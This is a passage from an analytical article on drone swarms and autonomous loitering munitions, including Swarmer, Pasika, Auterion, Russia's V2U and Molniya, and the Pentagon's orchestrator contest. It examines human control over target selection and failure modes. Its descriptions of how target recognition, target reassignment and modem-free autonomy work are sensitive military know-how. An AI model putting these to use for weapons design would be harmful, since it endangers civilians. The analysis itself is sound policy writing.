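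The account comes from Serhii Kupriienko, the founder of Swarmer, and from an unnamed Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the software more than a hundred times. The officer normally flies three drones and says that other units have flown up to eight. In Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025), Kupriienko cited more than 70,000 operations. That figure probably includes every kind of mission flown with the software, so it is a poor estimate of the number of team attacks.

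Both articles report that the crew for such a mission has shrunk from nine people to three. For three drones, that is a drop from three people per aircraft to one.

### Pasika's waiting drones

With Pasika, Ukrainian for "apiary", the operator finds and chooses every target. MEXC's *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders*, a repost of a November 2025 Forbes article, describes its use with first-person-view drones. The operator selects spots on a map and launches the drones together or one after another. The software flies them there and keeps them apart. They then circle, in radio contact with one another, until the operator sends them at a target.

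The operator can switch to the camera of any drone in the group to find and select a target. If that drone carries a terminal guidance module from another manufacturer, the module can complete the attack. The drones coordinate only their routes and spacing on their own. While the operator is busy with one drone, the others circle without attacking, so leaving them unattended only drains their batteries.

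Having several drones already in the air is most useful when many targets appear at once. A drone operator in Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Samosud, told The Economist that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults, which might have moved too quickly for drones launched one at a time. Sine's founders also claim that Pasika makes operations three to five times as efficient as ordinary FPV flying, but they do not define efficiency and, citing security, do not release feedback from units. They insist that Pasika is neither an autonomous swarm nor an AI controller, which seems a fair description of its attacks with FPV drones.

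Crews can also use it to drop bombs on places that somebody located earlier, such as a building or a firing position. The operator may approve these targets much longer before the strike than in an FPV attack, and the value of that approval depends on whether anyone has checked the target since.

### Lasar's Group and its five bombers

A heavy bomber drone spends most of its mission in transit. The target can be 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, more than 25 minutes of flying each way, and in an ordinary mass raid every drone has a pilot for the whole trip. Lasar's Group uses route-planning software to fly the drones in transit, according to *One pilot, five bombers*, an August 2026 Euromaidan Press article based on reporting by the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka. One pilot handles up to five bombers and connects to each for a few minutes to line up its strike.

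The article does not specify who finds the targets, but a unit that sends a bomber on a 25-minute flight has most likely located the target beforehand by other means. The pilot then lines up each attack separately, which makes this the clearest of the three cases of a human in the loop. The bombers share a pilot, but the article does not mention them exchanging information, so they are not really a team.

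The arrangement works because planners can predict when each bomber will need the pilot and schedule launches accordingly, which makes it much easier to raise fan-out. If each strike takes four minutes of her time, the unit can launch the bombers four minutes apart, so that each arrives as she finishes the previous strike. The robots in the OFFSET trials, by contrast, often needed help all at once.

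The number of aircraft per operator is a poor guide to who makes the decisions. The Lasar's Group pilot has five bombers and lines up every strike, while Swarmer's operator has three drones and leaves the order and timing of the bombing to software.

### How a team divides its targets

The simplest way to divide targets within a group is a fixed priority order. Britain has used this method for more than twenty years in Brimstone, an anti-tank missile that aircraft can fire in salvoes. The first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on. This keeps the missiles from all hitting the same tank. But if the first missile fails and the others still attack their own targets, the highest-priority target survives.

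Drones that stay in contact can make up for the loss of one of them. Each drone regularly reports that it is still flying and which target it has. When one stops reporting, another takes over its target. Lorenz Meier, who runs the American drone software company Auterion, told The Economist that its Nemyx software does this.

A more flexible method is bidding. Each drone calculates how much of its resources, such as flight time or battery, it would use to attack a target, and sends that number to the rest of the team. The drone with the lowest bid takes the target. No single computer has to assign the targets, so the team can carry on after losing any one drone. Swarmer's software compares distance, battery and bomb counts, which would work well as bids, although *Drone Swarms Go to War* does not say whether the software holds an auction. Kupriienko told Defense One that the drones can also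 exchange targets and choose a suitable payload for each.

In a toy example, an operator studies a scout's video and approves three targets. In order of priority, they are a rocket launcher, an ammunition truck and a mortar. Drones A, B and C are circling nearby with one charge each. Their bids are their flight times in seconds:

| Drone | Launcher | Truck | Mortar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 65 | 115 |
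| B | 65 | 50 | 75 |
| C | 115 | 80 | 50 |

The software offers the launcher first, and A wins it with a bid of 40 seconds. B then beats C's bid for the truck, and C is left with the mortar. The operator presses the button and all three aircraft set off.

Twenty seconds later, a Russian soldier shoots down A. The launcher has the highest priority, so the software offers it again. B is now 55 seconds from it and C is 110 seconds away, so B abandons the truck and turns towards the launcher. The truck has the next-highest priority and C is 65 seconds from it, so C abandons the mortar and turns towards the truck.

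| Target | Plan when the operator approved | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher | A, after 40 seconds | B, after 75 seconds |
| Truck | B, after 50 seconds | C, after 85 seconds |
| Mortar | C, after 50 seconds | No attack |

The operator had approved both of the targets the drones hit, but not the final pairing of drones with targets, or the delay. The truck exploded 35 seconds later than planned, long enough for someone to walk about 50 metres and reach it. The change in pairing could also cause harm. If C carried a bigger charge than B, its blast might hit a house that B's would not have reached, and the operator might have approved the truck only because she expected the smaller charge.

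Under a different rule, the drones would have killed different people. If B and C had kept their original targets, they would have destroyed the truck and the mortar on time, and the launcher's crew would have survived. Whoever set the rule, perhaps an engineer months earlier, influenced who died as much as the operator did.

### What keeps the teams small

All this bidding and reporting depends on a radio network between the drones. It usually takes the form of a mesh, in which each drone can pass on messages for the others. Short links within the group are harder for an enemy to disrupt than a long one back to the operator. The trouble is that traffic grows much faster than the team. If each of *n* drones sends a separate update to every other, one round takes *n*(*n* − 1) messages:

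| Drones | Messages per round |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 56 |
| 25 | 600 |
| 100 | 9,900 |

Engineers can reduce this by broadcasting one update to all the drones or by having each drone send updates only to its neighbours. But relayed updates arrive late, and some get lost. Two drones may then have conflicting records of which drone is assigned to which target, and both may attack the truck while no drone attacks the launcher.

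The Ukrainian officer said that Swarmer's small groups of drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded the network. *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that the software is designed for up to 690 drones, but by September 2025 the company had tested it with no more than 25, and combat missions normally used three. Some Ukrainian analysts told The Economist in 2026 that mature swarms of tens of drones were still two or three years away, largely because mesh networks are hard to enlarge.

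Cost is another limit. Andrii Chulyk, Sine's chief executive, estimated that an AI drone that can find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, against about $700 for a piloted night-vision FPV drone with target-lock software. His company argues that one automated drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on hard missions. If so, the automated drone is worth its higher price only on those missions.

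Yevhen Lesin, of the Ukrainian drone brigade Nemesis, warned that launching drones automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and increases the number of people needed. Most of the demand for autonomy is for simpler tasks than swarming. Chulyk estimates that reconnaissance accounts for 70 to 80 per cent of the present need. In one common arrangement, a quadcopter flies itself to an observation point and back while the pilot only turns the camera.

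### Teams and massed launches

Russia sends hundreds of Shaheds, long-range one-way drones of Iranian design, at Ukrainian cities in a night. It mixes them with decoys and spreads them over many routes and altitudes so that the defenders have too much to track and shoot at. Newspapers often call any large drone attack a swarm, but Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an article by Artem Veselov, calls this kind a salvo. The drones generally follow routes planners assigned them, and Veselov knows of no public evidence that hundreds of Shaheds redistribute their targets in flight or reorganise after losses.

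A salvo and a swarm look similar from the ground, especially when their routes are well timed. A practical way to tell them apart would be to shoot down one drone and watch the rest. The other drones in a salvo carry on as before, but one in a swarm may change course to take over the missing drone's job, as B did.

By this test Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb was not a swarm attack either, though it used 117 FPV drones and did great damage to Russian airbases. Veselov attributes its success to eighteen months of planning. He says Swarmer's software shows elements of real swarm behaviour, but only in small groups. Bob Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the Ukrainian attacks fell short of what many people would consider a full swarm, something like hundreds of drones moving and reacting together. He added that "even a small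 level of autonomous teaming would be impressive".

The size of an attack doesn't show whether the drones flew as a swarm or each had its own pilot. In March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow stretch of the front. The Economist suggested that swarms may have played a role, but a few hundred pilots could have produced the same attack.

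Earlier, in 2021, Israeli military officials told local media that they had used a swarm of small drones to locate, identify and attack militants in Gaza. The Economist treats this as the first combat swarm, but notes that it is unclear how the drones communicated. The Israeli military does not seem to have discussed swarming since, and some specialists suspect that the technology ran into difficulties. So the analysts who told the Journal that Swarmer's attacks were the first known *routine* use may well be right, even if Israel used a swarm first.

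### Auterion's five drones and one tank

A Bloomberg reporter watched five small quadcopters attack a working 1984 British tank that Auterion keeps on a farm in Maryland. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of her August 2026 article, describes the attack. The drones rose out of a cornfield and formed a V. On a handheld screen, the operator zoomed in on the lead drone's camera feed and marked five different patches of the tank. He then flipped up a red safety cover and pressed one button.

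The drones then flew the last 200 metres without further commands. Each had locked on to its own patch of pixels and would have followed the tank if it had moved. They hit the side of the tank one after another. Their charges were chalk, so the tank survived, although one drone caught fire.

This was a demonstration. In an earlier one in Florida, published in January 2026, Auterion's drones destroyed three inflatable tanks with real explosives. In Ukraine, drones with the company's technology attack autonomously but one at a time, according to Bloomberg. Meier claims 6,000 such strikes. He says that software also helped to identify the target in hundreds of strikes, and that a human commander always checks the software's choice before the drone attacks. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces told Bloomberg he could not comment. Earlier in the year, The Economist wrote that Auterion's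 method for reassigning a lost drone's target might already be in use in Ukraine, but Bloomberg's later, more specific account makes this less likely.

The Florida strike was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition for autonomous drone swarms. In a June 2026 trial, drones had to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. Some drones, from companies the Pentagon did not identify, proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the area of the operation. A Pentagon official thought the software had reverted to earlier training, in which it had learned to recognise white Toyota pickups in a desert. The human commanders rejected the proposals.

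The same official described the people in these trials as "on the loop" because the drones can find and attack a target by themselves, but he also said that a commander confirms the choice of target. If the drones have to wait for that confirmation, the commander is in the loop by the usual definitions, and that is why the pickups survived.

### One approval for many attacks

Auterion's demonstration is an easy case for human control because all five patches were on the same tank. The operator only had to judge that this was a tank he wanted to hit, and that judgement covered all five drones, as a gunner's judgement covers every round in a burst. It is harder to say whether a person is still in the loop when one button sends five drones at five different vehicles.

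There is a good argument that she is. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon lets an operator select a specific group of targets as well as a single one. A commander who gives an artillery battery a list of targets does not usually decide which gun fires at which, but people still regard the commander as having chosen the targets. In the toy example, the operator had looked at and approved every target the drones attacked. The ammunition truck was one of those targets, whether B or C attacked it.

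Russia's state arms company Rostec has described a similar system. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia develops coordinated drone swarm system based on Supercam UAVs*, one drone finds a target and passes its coordinates to the others, and once an operator confirms, several loitering munitions strike at the same time. Rostec says that one person could control up to ten attack drones. It reports preliminary field tests, but nobody outside the company has verified the system.

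The opposing argument is that an approval is only as good as the checking behind it, and a list makes checking harder. Suppose software proposes targets, and each proposal has a 95 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. A list of five is then completely right 77 per cent of the time, and a list of ten 60 per cent. If one button approves the whole list, the operator can approve an attack on a white pickup without having looked at it. If she notices the pickup, she needs a way to remove it from the list without cancelling the other nine attacks, or she will be tempted to let it through.

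The first argument seems right for an operator who has examined every target, could have removed any of them, and sees the attacks follow soon afterwards. Auterion's operator came close to this, as does a Pasika operator who sends several drones at targets she has just picked out. The argument does not cover an order to attack whatever a scout finds in a zone, which is one reading of how Swarmer's team works, because the person giving that order has approved a place and a kind of target but no specific target.

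Engineers could make the time limit explicit by having each approval expire. If the approvals in the toy example had lasted 60 seconds, the original plan would still have gone ahead, because all three attacks would have been over in 50 seconds. After A was lost, the software would have needed new approval before B hit the launcher and again before C hit the truck, and the operator could have checked who was now standing beside each target. But she would have needed a working link to answer, and jamming near the target may already have cut it.

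## The Russian V2U and other drones reported to choose their own targets

Several weapons reportedly choose their own targets after launch, so jamming would not keep them waiting for a human's approval. The evidence varies in strength, from an undisputed Israeli design of about 1990 to an informal remark a former minister made in Kyiv.

### Harpy and Kargu-2

Israel's Harpy, in use since about 1990, finds and attacks radars without an operator. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences, and it circles there. When it detects a radar signal that matches one in its memory, it dives at the transmitter and explodes, without anyone approving the attack or looking at the target first.

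The Harpy causes less alarm than a drone with a camera because few things except military radars emit the signals it detects, so it is unlikely to attack a bus by mistake. It can still kill civilians standing next to the antenna, since it cannot detect them. An enemy can hide a radar from it by switching the radar off, but the air defences then cannot use that radar to find aircraft, which helps the attacker almost as much as destroying it.

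The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and recognises targets with a camera. It became famous through a report by the UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya (United Nations, 2021). In the spring of 2020, the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli drove back the forces of its rival Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that large armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It described the autonomous systems as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

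That describes how someone had set up the weapons. The passage does not identify any attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or name a victim. The word "or" also leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a larger, remotely piloted drone hit a particular convoy. An operator can also fly a Kargu-2 by hand, and the wreckage would look the same. The panel, whose job included investigating breaches of the embargo, did find that Turkey had breached it by sending the weapon to Libya.

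Press accounts went further than the panel. According to SyriacPress' *Turkey likely used lethal autonomous weapons systems in Libya* (2021), the panel had stated that Turkey likely used an autonomous weapon against human targets "for the first time". The panel's passage does not claim this was the first such use. The panel also listed a Harpy among the weapons that reached the Tripoli government's side. This listing attracted far less attention, although nobody doubts that a Harpy attacks without an operator.

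### What Ukrainian analysts found inside the V2U

The V2U is a small Russian loitering munition with a wingspan of 1.2 metres. Ukraine's military intelligence agency first spotted it at a "Tanker Day" event in Kazan in September 2024 and published details in June 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). It was unclear which company had developed it. The agency said the drone's key feature was its ability "to autonomously search for and select targets", as quoted in Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025).

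The electric version cruises at 60 kilometres an hour for up to an hour, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* adds that it carries a warhead of up to three kilograms, and that a petrol version can travel more than 100 kilometres. Put together, the published accounts suggest an attack like this:

1. The crew loads a map and images of the kinds of target the drone should look for. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* lists tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences.
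2. The drone flies low, without relying on satellite navigation. A laser measures its height above the ground, and the computer compares the rise and fall of the terrain with the map.
3. A camera sends pictures to a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American chip company Nvidia. It reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available program that draws a box around each object it recognises and gives the box a label and a confidence score.
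4. If the label is on the list and the score is high enough, the drone dives.

The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 also had a mobile network modem, which an operator could have used to watch the video and choose the target. According to the security news site iHLS, the V2U could fly either by itself or under a pilot's control. A human may therefore have been in, on or out of the loop in any of its early attacks.

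But CSIS reports that V2Us recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of outside communication. No operator could have watched or stopped those drones after launch.

The late-2025 drones probably did choose their own targets. The best evidence is their recognition software, because a drone bound for fixed coordinates does not need to recognise a tank. The Jetson is weaker evidence, since a drone could use one just to navigate by camera. The missing radio does not show that software chose the target, because a drone can also fly without an operator to coordinates that planners chose, as many Shaheds do. CSIS, which drew on Ukrainian examinations of the wreckage, similarly writes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system.

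In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* gave a more sceptical assessment, stating that drones with machine learning still needed human guidance, for example to identify a target, and generally some communication with an operator. This was reasonable for the V2Us known at the time, which still had modems.

### Coloured wings and a village market

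Drones without radios need another way to avoid all attacking the same tank. According to the Economist article in The Straits Times, each V2U has wings of a different colour, which determines its place in a fixed order of attack, much like that of Brimstone missiles. But if the second drone detects that the first has missed, it attacks the first drone's target instead.

Jamming cannot interfere with this method, but smoke or dusk can. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may take its place in the order, and the drones behind then each move up too. Suppose that red, orange, yellow and green drones, in that order, are approaching four targets when orange loses sight of red in smoke. If orange treats red as lost, it moves up to the first target, yellow to the second and green to the third. Red is still heading for the first target, so that target gets two drones and the fourth gets none.

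It is uncertain whether V2Us work like this. CSIS infers from images that the drones may recognise each other by their wing markings, but says it cannot confirm this. CSIS also describes groups of six or seven drones that take evasive action after losing a member and then regroup.

Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* relays a Ukrainian observer's account of a group attack on the village of Velykyi Burluk on 24 May 2025. The observer, named Serhii, reported that seven V2Us formed a circle above the village and then dived at cars and people in the market. He said only one of the seven had colourful wings, which fits poorly with a system in which every drone has its own colour.

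CSIS interprets the incident as a decision by the group, saying the drones left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians. But outsiders would have had difficulty learning the planned mission, and V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator could have sent the drones to the market. If the software did choose the market, either it mistook civilian cars for military vehicles or someone had put cars on its target list.

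### Fully autonomous, but not end to end

In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS says that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy". The next sentence says that Russia has come closest and calls the V2U "fully autonomous". The two statements are compatible only if "fully autonomous" is a lower standard than "true end-to-end edge autonomy".

CSIS uses "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a commander gives the drone a goal and the drone plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike it. The V2U does not meet this definition because people still choose where to send it, load the map and define the targets.

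The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon is much easier to meet because it concerns only selecting and engaging targets. The Harpy meets it with 1990s electronics, and a V2U without a modem does too if its software works as Ukrainian analysts describe. The V2U can therefore be an autonomous weapon even though people prepare most of its mission.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

A Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reconstructed the attack from accounts from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

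The drone was a Molniya, a cheap model aeroplane of foam and plywood with a warhead. In an ordinary Molniya, a pilot chooses the target and software only finishes the attack, much as in a Ukrainian FPV drone with terminal guidance. The investigators say the operators of this one instead programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, using stored images of the terrain to stay on course. Once it was close, they say, the software was to choose the exact point to hit, most likely a propane tank.

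The drone failed to get round a building near the station, hit a wall and exploded before reaching its destination. According to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, it killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence that no pilot was involved. The drone was one of a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. Molniyas recovered in the city had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Ukrainian officials also said that the data on the fatal drone's computer was unencrypted, so experts could examine the terrain images and code listing the types of target. If so, the code shows that the software was searching for targets, which the missing antennas alone do not show.

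Outsiders have confirmed less than this. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones from the Russian tests. Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that the drones' computers were Jetson Orins, but photographs cannot show what software they ran. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

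The deaths are weak evidence about how well software recognises targets. The drone killed three people because its operators had sent it to a petrol station in a city, where people were nearby, and it flew into a wall. If it had worked as intended, it would have blown up a propane tank there and might have killed more. Local air defence officials say that Russia has also aimed these drones at fuel pumps and military recruitment centres, in tests that Ukraine says began in May. Responsibility for such deaths is a question for the United Nations talks.

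The published evidence also does not settle how much the software chose. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons technology specialist, calls the drone's autonomy partial because people picked the general target area. If the petrol station counts as the target, the software only chose where to hit it, as a guided missile might aim for the thinnest armour on a tank, and the Pentagon could call the weapon semi-autonomous. If the drone would have attacked any propane tank it came across, it was autonomous.

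The technology could spread quickly. A Jetson costs a few hundred dollars and CSIS puts the original Molniya at about $300, so adding a Jetson would roughly double the price of a very cheap weapon. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the larger Molniya-2 in September 2025.

### Tests in Crimea, near Bakhmut and in Sweden

In July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, said Ukraine also had a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio connection to a pilot. Ukraine had tested it in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it, according to Kramer (2026), *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*. The strikes were against fuel storage sites and military equipment, and Fedorov said they had killed no civilians, according to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans,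 and there’s no going back*.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the V2U, because it is one politician's account and there is no wreckage to examine. Fedorov also named the weapon among the technologies he would like to work on if he moved to the private sector. A fuel depot does not move, so a person could have selected it before launch, as the Russian operators selected the petrol station. Attacking mobile equipment would require the software to do more of the choosing.

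The tests seem to conflict with Ukraine's rule that a human must verify the target in the final stages, because an operator cannot do so when the drone has no communications link. Fedorov did not say in the published interview whether the tests were exempt.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian manufacturer, describes an earlier and more drastic test, which took place about two years before he spoke of it. By his account, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) repeats the story from New Scientist with the caveat "if true". McAuliffe doubts that the drones selected their own targets, because they were reportedly pre-programmed. Kokhanovskyy wants Ukraine to relax its ban on full autonomy and is building an automated battery of 64 interceptor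 drones, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

In September 2026 the press reported on a Swedish drone test from the previous winter. The start-up Scaleout Systems supplied the software and BAE Systems Bofors the drone. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) stresses that the drone relied on a map a human had drawn. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a person started the mission by pressing a button. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, located several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds in total.

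The drone did not need a link, but a pilot stood by to take over. People had also set up the mission to attack an armoured engineering vehicle. The test showed that a small computer can carry out the search and attack, but it did not show that the computer can tell such a vehicle from a civilian excavator on a busy road.

Scaleout described another demonstration in February, with a Jetson in a different aircraft. A drone without a distance sensor can estimate how far away an object is if it knows the object's real size:

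distance = focal length × real size ÷ size in the picture.

A wrong label can also cause an error in the drone's estimate of a target's position when the software calculates distance from the target's assumed length. Suppose the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels and a vehicle appears 20 pixels long. If the software labels it an eight-metre military vehicle, it calculates a distance of 1,000 × 8 ÷ 20 = 400 metres. If the vehicle is actually a five-metre van, it is only 250 metres away.

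### What people can still limit before launch

McAuliffe writes that Russia defines human control as the ability to set a weapon's parameters or deactivate it, without requiring a person to verify each target. After Russia removed the V2U's modem, nobody could deactivate the drone in flight, so people could control it only by setting its parameters before launch.

| Weapon | Where people sent it | What it was to attack | Who could stop it in flight |
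|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | A search area | Radars with matching signals | Nobody |
| V2U, late 2025 | An area on a stored map | Objects that look like certain military vehicles | Nobody |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | One petrol station | Most likely propane tanks | Nobody |
| Quadcopters near Bakhmut | A part of the front | Everything they met | Apparently nobody |
| Swedish test drone | An area on a map | An armoured engineering vehicle | A standby pilot |

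An area limit depends on the drone locating itself correctly. If a V2U mistakes one valley for another, it will search the wrong area and treat every matching object there as a permitted target.

A limit on flight time matters because the unit's information goes out of date, and a V2U takes 40 minutes to reach an area 40 kilometres away. Published accounts of these weapons mention no deliberate time limit. The V2U's battery limits its flight to about an hour, or longer with a petrol engine.

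Limiting the type of target works well for the Harpy because few civilian objects resemble military radars. For a drone with a camera, the limit is a list of objects to be identified by appearance, so a tank still matches the list when its crew is trying to surrender. Whoever sets the list must also decide what the drone does if it finds no listed target, such as crash in a field or attack something less valuable.

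The effect of these limits depends on the accuracy of the software. The hypothetical unit was looking for an anti-aircraft launcher in a square ten kilometres on a side. Suppose the square also contains 200 civilian trucks, and the software recognises the launcher 80 per cent of the time and mistakes 1 per cent of the trucks for it. The drone encounters the vehicles in random order and attacks the first match.

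On average, 200 × 0.01 = 2 civilian trucks will match, against 0.8 launchers. The drone hits a civilian truck in about 63 per cent of such missions, even though the software correctly rejects 99 per cent of civilian trucks. With the same software, the figure falls to about 1 per cent if the unit knows enough about the launcher's location to narrow the search to a single square kilometre containing the launcher and two civilian trucks.

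### The same mistake in every drone

Suppose good limits reduce errors to 1 per cent of attacks. An army that launches 500 attacks should then expect five errors. If each error has its own cause, such as a glint of sunlight or a muddy lens, the total will usually be close to five.

But all the drones may run the same software. If it has learned to take a certain farm trailer for a rocket launcher, every drone that meets such a trailer will make the same mistake. The average can still be five errors, while the range of outcomes is very different:

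| How errors occur | Average errors in 500 attacks | Chance of no errors | Chance of more than ten | Errors in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each attack separately | 5 | 0.7% | About 1% | Usually 11 or 12 |
| In ten waves of 50, each all right or all wrong | 5 | 90% | 10% | At least 50 |
| All 500 together | 5 | 99% | 1% | 500 |

Real fleets would fall between these cases, since not every drone would encounter the trailer. The Patriot software's overly broad criteria in 2003 were a flaw of this kind. The training that led drones in the Swarm Forge trial to propose attacking white pickups was apparently another. If those drones had had no radio, a commander could not have rejected the proposal.

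Human crews can also share a mistake, for instance after a bad briefing, but 500 pilots differ in training and temperament. Some of them would probably take a second look at the trailer, and they would talk about it afterwards. The crew of a V2U without a modem learns what the drone hit only if somebody sends another drone to look or Russian troops recover the wreckage, so a flaw shared by the drones could last through many attacks.

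Because the drones share software, one update can fix a known flaw in all of them. iHLS reports that Russia seems to test between 20 and 50 V2Us a day and to update the recognition software weekly. Frequent updates also make the software harder to check. Software with a 1 per cent error rate has about a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 300 attacks, so an army would need about 300 flawless trials to be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. At 20 to 50 flights a day, that takes 6 to 15 days, and a new version may arrive before the trials end. Even 300 flawless flights over summer fields would not reveal a flaw that appears only in snow.

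## The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, with one operator for a mixed fleet

A V2U without a modem has no operator once it is in the air. The Pentagon wants to keep the operator but have that person control many more vehicles. Its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (AVO) project is developing orchestration software to do this. A sailor would speak or type an instruction, and the software would divide it into tasks for drones, robot boats and ground vehicles from several manufacturers.

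### A contest with elimination rounds

The project began as a contest on 13 January 2026. The organisers are the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon; the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which develops drone forces; and the Navy. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announces up to $100 million in awards. Companies had twelve days to apply. They then go through increasingly difficult rounds, called sprints, and drop out if they fail to complete one. Those that perform well go straight on to contracts for fielding the software.

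Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a service member without special training to command a group of vehicles. That is a harder goal than OFFSET's, because OFFSET's commanders had worked on their system for years.

The contest has five phases, according to Manson's February 2026 Bloomberg report, *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*. The first involves only software, and real vehicles come later. Subsequent phases include "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", so the Pentagon wants the software for attacks as well as for moving vehicles around.

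SpaceX and its AI company xAI entered the contest to work on the whole project. OpenAI supported Applied Intuition's bid but limited its part to converting commanders' instructions into digital commands. Google won a place and then withdrew after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the project. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the evaluation focused on software that works with many kinds of vehicle and lets operators "task, manage and understand" them. ExecutiveGov reports that evaluators tested each entry live and considered whether it reduced the operator's workload and could integrate different vehicles. The Pentagon gave no scores, fleet sizes or error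 rates, but will publish the results when the contest ends. The contest was supposed to take about six months and had already taken ten.

### From Replicator to an Autonomous Warfare Command

The contest followed Replicator, an initiative the Pentagon unveiled in August 2023 to field thousands of uncrewed systems, cheap enough to lose, by August 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *DOD Replicator Initiative*, 2026). The Pentagon had only hundreds by the deadline, according to Responsible Statecraft, which cites the same research service.

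Defense One's commentary *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) argues that perhaps Replicator's most critical failure was never obtaining software able to command large swarms of different drones. Without such software, every additional drone needs an additional operator, so buying more drones would not have solved the whole problem.

DAWG absorbed Replicator in late 2025. It received $225.9 million for the 2026 financial year, and the Trump administration asked Congress for $54.6 billion for 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). But $53.6 billion of that depends on a separate budget bill, which looked increasingly unlikely to pass by September, Breaking Defense reported in *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026).

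In the same report, DAWG's director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, describes visiting a special forces exercise that used six to eight unmanned systems, each requiring different skills. He recommended choosing one or two and standardising on them. An orchestrator instead lets a force keep its different systems by hiding the differences from the operator. A force that strictly followed Marks's advice would have less need of one.

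On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would both buy and use drones. The command needs legislation (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A team called Project Agincourt is preparing it, and a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The team's chief operating officer, Navy SEAL Max Strasiser, also spoke for the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (AVO) in the November announcement, so the new command will probably inherit the software.

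### From one sentence to sixty tasks

The Pentagon's guidance to companies includes sample instructions. One tells vehicles to hold position, save battery and await further orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Suppose a lieutenant guarding a harbour says this to four robot boats and eight small drones. The competitors may divide the work differently, but an orchestrator could handle it like this:

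1. Speech recognition turns the lieutenant's words into text.
2. A language model turns the text into a structured order, with an action (hold), the vehicles it applies to (all twelve) and a condition (a threat crosses the line).
3. Planning software assigns tasks. Two boats watch the line with radar, one drone circles above it, and the other vehicles wait with their engines off.
4. The lieutenant looks at the plan on a screen and approves it.
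5. The vehicles carry out the plan and report back when they have a link.

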